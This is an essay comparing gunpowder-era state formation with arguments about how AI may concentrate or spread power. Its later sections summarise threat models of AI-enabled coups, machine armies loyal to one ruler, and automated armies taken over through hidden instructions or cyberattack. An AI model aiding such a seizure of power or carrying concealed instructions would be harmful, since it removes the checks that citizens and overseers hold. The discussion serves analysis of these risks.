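The last test uses limestone, which builders needed for both stone and mortar. Before 1450, cities near limestone were more likely to build stone walls. After 1450 they were no more likely to do so than other cities, as one would expect if states were paying to build walls wherever they needed them.

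The delay is a problem for the theory. Italian engineers had perfected the artillery fortress by about 1525, but the link between fortresses and disappearing borders shows up only around the Thirty Years' War (1618–48). Mangini and Petroff reply that this was the first war to threaten nearly every city in the region, and that no city would give up its independence without a threat. That is reasonable, but it implies that the war mattered at least as much as the fortresses. Armies may also have fought hardest over places that were both worth fortifying and likely to change hands. The study is the only one of the group that directly measures a response to gunpowder, but it doesn't show that gunpowder caused the consolidation. It also leaves out Britain, western France and nearly all of Italy.

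Their theory does explain why rich cities could stay independent for longer. A city that could pay for modern walls itself did not need a state to protect it. Large states could be vulnerable if they were too decentralized to move money from the interior to the border.

### Whether small states disappeared

That explanation partly answered the political scientist Scott Abramson, whose *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017) is the main statistical case against Tilly. Abramson mapped European states at five-year intervals from 1100 to 1790. As Cederman and colleagues report, he found that the typical state became smaller over those centuries and that large states were more likely to disappear than small ones. He thought fertile soil and the growth of towns explained the pattern of states better than war did.

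Cederman and colleagues matched Abramson's maps from 1490 onwards with a list of 346 wars between states. They found that Europe had become much more concentrated. Their index, the probability that two places picked at random belong to the same state, rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, while the number of states fell only from 263 to 215.

These results are compatible, because a few states can grow enormously while most stay small. On a continent of 100 equal states, the index is 0.01. If one state conquers 49 others, it holds half the land and the index rises to about 0.26, but the typical state is as small as before. Abramson's average gives a tiny principality the same weight as France, while the index gives most weight to the states that hold most of the land.

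The studies also disagree less about survival than they appear to. Cederman and colleagues confirm that large states disappeared more often than small ones overall. When they separate war from peace, they find that this was true in peacetime, when dynastic unions could end a large state without a battle, but that small states were more likely to disappear in wartime.

The two studies do conflict over what drove the process. Cederman and colleagues find that larger states gained more land than smaller ones, and that this advantage was much greater when they were at war with each other. States that had already conquered a lot tended to conquer more, much as in Rogers's cycle of guns, conquest and taxes. However, this effect is too small to detect in one test, which allows for permanent differences between countries. The role of war also varied by state. War accounts for most of Prussia's growth,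 but France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting between 1490 and the Revolution. The Habsburgs made many of their early gains through marriage and their later ones largely through wars with the Ottomans.

The findings support Tilly fairly well on consolidation, as long as his argument isn't taken to mean that small states were doomed. Neither study isolates the effect of gunpowder. Abramson did not link his border data to wars, and Cederman and colleagues count wars without regard to the weapons used. They also find that consolidation became even more dramatic after the French Revolution, when cannon had already been breaking walls for more than 350 years.

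### Kings, parliaments and passing armies

Bigger states did not necessarily have stronger rulers. In *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution*, Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025) test internal centralization more directly by following 101 territories in nine western European monarchies from 1500 to 1800. At the start, each territory had a parliament that could refuse taxes and a monarch who decided how to spend them. Parliaments were reluctant to pay for wars they could not control. This deadlock became more dangerous as wars became more expensive, and it could end in two ways, with the monarch taking over taxation or parliament taking over spending.

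By 1789 more than half of the territories had become absolutist and 10 percent had become parliamentary. Most of the rest lay on the edges of their monarchies and kept the old division. Cox and colleagues think absolutism was more common because a king could act alone and deal with his territories one at a time, while the defenders of parliaments had to organize. The proportions need careful interpretation, since about four-fifths of the territories belonged to France or Spain. The parliamentary minority included England and the northern Netherlands, two of the states most successful at paying for war.

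War made the absolutist route more likely. A monarch who had been at war throughout the previous decade was 3.6 percentage points more likely in any given year to try to reduce parliament's power over taxes than one who had not fought at all. Over ten years of constant war, that implies about a 31 percent chance of at least one attempt, assuming that a territory at peace had no chance of one. These figures include attempts that provoked a major revolt and failed.

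Even a king who gained the right to impose taxes could lose control of much of the revenue. Kings needed loans quickly, and lenders did not trust them. In 1542 Charles V let the provincial parliaments of the Netherlands collect a new tax and borrow against it on his behalf. Lenders felt safer because the money to repay them never passed through his hands. Other monarchs copied the arrangement, giving towns and provinces lasting control over part of the revenue in exchange for loans. All but one of the absolutist monarchies in the sample decentralized spending this way.

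The Ottoman sultan already controlled both taxes and spending, so there was no deadlock over them for costly wars to break. Cox and colleagues use this to explain why war enlarged the Ottoman state without changing its fiscal constitution. The Ottoman case is another reason to doubt that expensive weapons had the same political effect everywhere.

The estimates cover war in general, including naval and colonial wars. They also come from comparing territories within the same year, which removes the effect of anything that changed across Europe at once. The spread of cannon and fortresses was largely such a change, so this method could not isolate its effect.

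*Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, a working paper by Bosshart and Weigand (2025), has the best evidence that war itself caused centralization. It follows 2,230 towns in the Holy Roman Empire from 1500 to 1789, 863 of which had troops present during the Thirty Years' War. Exposure to troops made a town 67 percent more likely to lose its regional parliament and about 88 percent more likely to be taxed directly by the ruler. It also doubled the number of military personnel who came from the town.

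Armies might have chosen towns that were already different, so Bosshart and Weigand used military letters and maps to reconstruct the routes commanders took and others they considered. Armies passed through many towns only because they lay on the quickest road between two fortresses. Comparisons based on these routes gave much the same result.

The explanation has more to do with feeding troops than with their weapons. Soldiers without supplies plundered, so rulers set up an orderly system of taxing towns to feed them. The effect came mainly from towns where the army was on the local ruler's side, which suggests that organization mattered more than destruction. After the war, rulers kept the system and used it against the parliaments. They also suppressed town institutions, and more local nobles became the rulers' officers. Many of these armies belonged to the contractors Parrott describes,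 so rulers could gain power over their subjects in a war fought largely by troops they did not own.

This outcome was avoidable. Subjects of the Empire could sue their ruler in the Imperial High Court. The court could not enforce its judgments directly, but it had enough prestige that powerful princes hesitated to ignore it. In towns with a history of such lawsuits, the arrival of troops did not make the loss of parliament any more likely. Towns that sued may have been unusually determined to defend their rights, which could itself explain this result. Bosshart and Weigand therefore also used the unexpected deaths of regional judges, which made the court harder to reach for reasons unrelated to a town's politics. Gunpowder plays almost no part in their account. Fortresses matter because they determined where armies marched, but Bosshart and Weigand measure the presence of soldiers, who would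 have needed food whatever weapons they carried.

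## What strategists infer for AI, and where the comparison fails

Writers who use gunpowder to predict the effects of AI disagree about what gunpowder did. Some think it gave power to ordinary people with guns, while others think it strengthened large states. Several prominent predictions are instead based on comparisons with mainframe computers, the printing press or electricity.

### Machines in place of armed citizens

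In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, contrasts AI with the personal computer revolution, which Californian hobbyists helped to start in the 1970s by building small, cheap alternatives to IBM's mainframes. AI is moving in the opposite direction. More computing power, data and electricity make a model more capable, so developers build ever larger data centres. Barak worries that the few who can afford them will capture all the economic value, and that concentration of power could be the "default path". He does not think it inevitable, because voters and legislators can give up some efficiency to protect individual autonomy. His reasoning resembles Parker's in that only a rich owner can pay for the technology, but he compares AI with the mainframe.

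In *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), the economics writer Noah Smith returns to an essay he wrote in 2013. In that essay, a nobleman of about 1400 has trained for war all his life, but a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training shoots him off his horse. Smith argues that guns were cheap and easy to learn, so the Age of the Gun was also an "age of People Power", a phrase that First Things' *The New Gunpowder* quotes. He expects autonomous drones to become cheaper than infantry at any scale, which would give power to whoever controls the machines.

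Cheap drones may not spread power even if cheap guns did, because a gun needs somebody to fire it, and that person can refuse. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay published online, argues that robot soldiers may obey orders that human soldiers would balk at. It also suggests that governments, however unpopular, may be able to keep producing weapons and to find and destroy dissenters cheaply. Mass protests would then be easy to ignore.

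Both writers credit the handgun with spreading power, while Parker's argument concerns fortresses and sieges that only rich governments could afford. The two claims are compatible because they concern different weapons. Smith uses both, since he also cites Tilly's view that war made the modern state.

The claim about handguns has a serious problem with dates. A reader commenting on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that longbows, pikes and guns had convincingly challenged mounted knights by about 1500, and asks, "so then where was the democracy?" The history of parliaments strengthens the objection, since most of the territories that Cox and colleagues followed became absolutist just when muskets were taking over the battlefield. Another comment's explanation is that untrained peasants have little leverage because they are easy to replace, whereas a large class of skilled and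 fairly prosperous soldiers, such as the heavy infantry of Athens, can demand a vote. England's archers fit the latter description better than its musketeers did.

The essay's own examples include Napoleon's mass conscription, which came three centuries after 1500. At most, firearms made popular government possible once states needed whole populations to fight. This weakens the claim that guns brought democracy more than it weakens the prediction about machines, because a ruler who needs no soldiers would be in a new position regardless of what muskets did.

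### Small groups with cheap weapons

Davidson and Rees-Mogg (1997), in *The Sovereign Individual*, begin from the opposite view of gunpowder and predict the opposite outcome. Davidson wrote investment newsletters in the United States, and Rees-Mogg had edited *The Times* of London. Their central idea is the return on violence, or how much an attacker gains for the effort. According to a reader's summary, *Sovereign individual*, castles made attacks slow and not worth the effort, so medieval kings were weak and their states small. Gunpowder made attacks worthwhile. From then on, according to the notes in Organic Design's *The Sovereign Individual*, the size of a force mattered more than the efficiency of the government behind it, which favoured the nation-state.

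Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected microprocessors to reverse five centuries of this growth. They thought small groups would be able to use and resist violence effectively, and encrypted transactions would hide wealth from tax collectors. They predicted that governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50 to 70 percent, but no fall close to that size had happened by 2026.

Their historical argument is also shaky. If castles kept states small by making sieges last for months, artillery fortresses should have done the same, because they made sieges long again. Yet armies grew enormously in the age of the artillery fortress, and power in Europe became more concentrated. And if Black is right that stable government came before military strength, large states would not necessarily fall apart if they lost their military advantage.

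Even the book's most prominent admirer, the investor Peter Thiel, does not think AI will confirm its argument. Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, report that his preface to a new edition in 2020 called AI a centralizing technology that suits the state, and cryptocurrency a liberating one. They note that he has nevertheless invested in OpenAI and built Palantir, an AI-based data company that sells to governments.

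In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (The New Atlantis, spring 2026), Stephen Sims makes a more current argument that AI spreads power. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and struck bombers as far away as Siberia. It had trained the drones to recognize the aircraft using photographs of an old one in a museum. Twelve days later, Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radars and missile sites before a bombing campaign. Large states had always assumed that bases deep in their territory were safe. Sims thinks that rebels and terrorists will soon be able to make such attacks too, but his two main examples are both attacks by states with formidable intelligence services.

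Sims uses the printing press as his model. Printing helped to break the religious unity of Europe, but the Catholic Church responded by becoming more centralized and more professional. Sims expects capable states to react to cheap drones in the same way, with hardened borders and AI systems that scan communications and reading habits for signs of discontent. Weaker states would lose control of territory to warlords or companies. As a precedent for the companies, he cites the Hudson's Bay Company, which raised militias and enforced laws across much of North America.

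Sims predicts that strong states will centralize internally and weak ones will fragment. This resembles Gennaioli and Voth's finding that costly war favoured united countries over divided ones, although the weapons Sims considers are cheap.

### Cost, electricity and doubts about drones

Some defence scholars keep the comparison with gunpowder but apply it to cost. They argue that greater lethality, range or speed seldom gives a state a lasting advantage, while a change in the cost of fighting can. Longbows let rulers equip more men for the same money. Artillery fortresses made attack slow and expensive, but could also ruin a builder such as Siena. For a war between great powers, these scholars advise buying many cheap, expendable drones to use up the enemy's expensive missiles. They also consider public support, since a government that risks fewer soldiers needs less of it to fight a war.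 Their argument is much closer to Parker's than Smith's story of the farmer and the nobleman is, but it explains less about who will govern than about who can keep fighting.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, think electricity is a better guide. They object to treating AI as a single weapon, like the nuclear bomb. Electricity was a general-purpose technology. It kept improving, had uses almost everywhere and changed the technologies around it, so its military effects were broad and slow. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

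The countries that gained most from electricity had many electrical firms and engineers. Britain had these before the First World War, but Russia did not. At Tannenberg in 1914, German forces could listen to Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills, and found Russia far closer to Britain. The test is clever, but it compares only one pair of countries.

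If AI followed the same timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That already looks late. In a 2025 exercise, American troops approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds, according to Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries*, which also cites gunpowder as knowledge that once gave armies an edge. The point about industry has held up better, and it suggests that cheap AI will not automatically close the gap between states, because richer ones have more engineers and factories to use it with.

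Mandle (2026), in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, argues that drones have not brought a revolution, since they have not decided wars, defences against them are improving, and they still depend on people. Houthi rebels have forced the US Navy to shoot down cheap drones with far costlier munitions, but Mandle regards this as an old tactic with new equipment. He reports that small piloted drones account for only 10 to 15 percent of the vehicles destroyed in Ukraine, often after a mine or missile has stopped the vehicle. Smith quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman as saying that drones cause most daily casualties. Both claims could be right, since Mandle is counting vehicles and Kofman is counting people.

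Mandle's essay appeared in August 2026, but much of its evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. He also makes a large exception for fully autonomous swarms, which he thinks would be revolutionary because human operators could not react fast enough. He and Smith therefore disagree mostly about whether such weapons have arrived.

### Costly to train, cheap to copy

Each bastion had to be built from scratch, and a besieging army had to be fed every day. A frontier model's costs are very different. Training it is a huge fixed cost, but anyone who has the resulting file can copy it for almost nothing. Running the copies then costs money each time.

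In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better methods were cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of performance to about a third of the previous year's amount. Both rates are rough estimates from early 2025. If both trends held for two years, training a new frontier model would take about 20 times as much computation as the old one did, while matching the old one would take about a ninth as much. Fewer developers could then train frontier models, though many more could match the previous frontier.

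Developers lose much of their control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because they cannot recall copies that people already have. In this respect, open-weight models are more like the muskets that reached Indian villages than like siege guns. The best ones are some months behind the most advanced models.

How much this spreads power depends on whether a delay of a few months matters. A rebel group that wants help with a cyberattack can wait for the open-weight version. Between great powers, a short lead could be decisive if *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is right that AI might give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power that even nuclear weapons could not check. The spread of power also depends on how many copies of a model are needed. One copy runs on modest equipment, but millions at once need data centres. According to *Defining Extreme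 AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI.

### Firms own the models, governments control the chips

Private companies have paid for most AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts private investment in AI in the United States at over $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on AI research, excluding defence, in the 2025 fiscal year. Private ownership of military power is not new, since private contractors raised many of the armies of the Thirty Years' War. But those contractors made their money from rulers' wars, whereas AI companies have a large civilian market and depend less on any one government.

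The supply of advanced AI chips is so narrow that a government can use it to restrict its rivals' AI, a kind of control that no ruler in western Europe had over his rivals' cannon. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia's products made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though some Chinese developers have got around the controls by renting computing power in data centres abroad. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but a government that controls chips may still be able to slow the spread of models it does not own.

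Controlling a foreign company's chips differs from controlling a domestic company, however, and a government and its domestic companies may prefer to cooperate. Gane and Burrows point to Palantir's contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million, and its $30 million contract to build a platform for American immigration enforcement. In their view, authority moves into privately owned systems that are hard to challenge once a government depends on them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. It recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

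### Soldiers and taxpayers could bargain

Early modern rulers depended on people even when they mistreated them. Unpaid Spanish troops mutinied, and parliaments withheld taxes. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this dependence still limits dictators, who rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. Machine soldiers and police that followed one person's orders could not desert as those supporters can, unless somebody had designed them to.

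*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to ordinary government. A government cannot treat its soldiers and police too badly, or harm the part of the population they come from, without risking overthrow. Citizens can also revolt as a last resort. AI could weaken both checks by replacing the soldiers and by predicting unrest early enough to stop it. Rulers have long tried to escape the first check by hiring outsiders, as French kings did with Swiss mercenaries, but they still had to pay these soldiers.

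One objection is that force alone cannot make a conquered or rebellious country useful to its ruler. In the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a critic argues that no number of robots could protect mines against a truly hostile population unless the owner was willing to kill or expel nearly everyone. A government that wants a working economy therefore still needs people to accept its rule. The reply is that this need shrinks as machines take over the work. Much then depends on how far automation spreads beyond the army and how ruthless the ruler is.

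MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that enemies or insiders could take over an automated army through hidden instructions or a cyberattack, so automation might shift a ruler's fear from his generals to his engineers. Human soldiers are also not obsolete yet. Mandle notes that Ukraine can build about four million drones a year but is still dangerously short of troops.

Taxpayers could lose their leverage in a similar way. If AI did most of the work, income would go mainly to the owners of capital and land, and a government could fund itself by taxing a few large companies. It would then have to bargain with those companies instead of millions of workers, much as Charles V had to satisfy his lenders.

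The wars of the gunpowder era offer no example of a ruler who could do without people, so they cannot show what would happen if one could. They do show that being needed by a ruler gave people little protection by itself. In the Thirty Years' War, German rulers depended on their towns for food, money and recruits, yet many of those towns lost their parliaments, though access to a respected court seems to have protected some. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise put their hopes in institutional safeguards, such as spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies and keeping the best models available to many parties. They want these arrangements in place early, while the people who would benefit still have something to bargain with.
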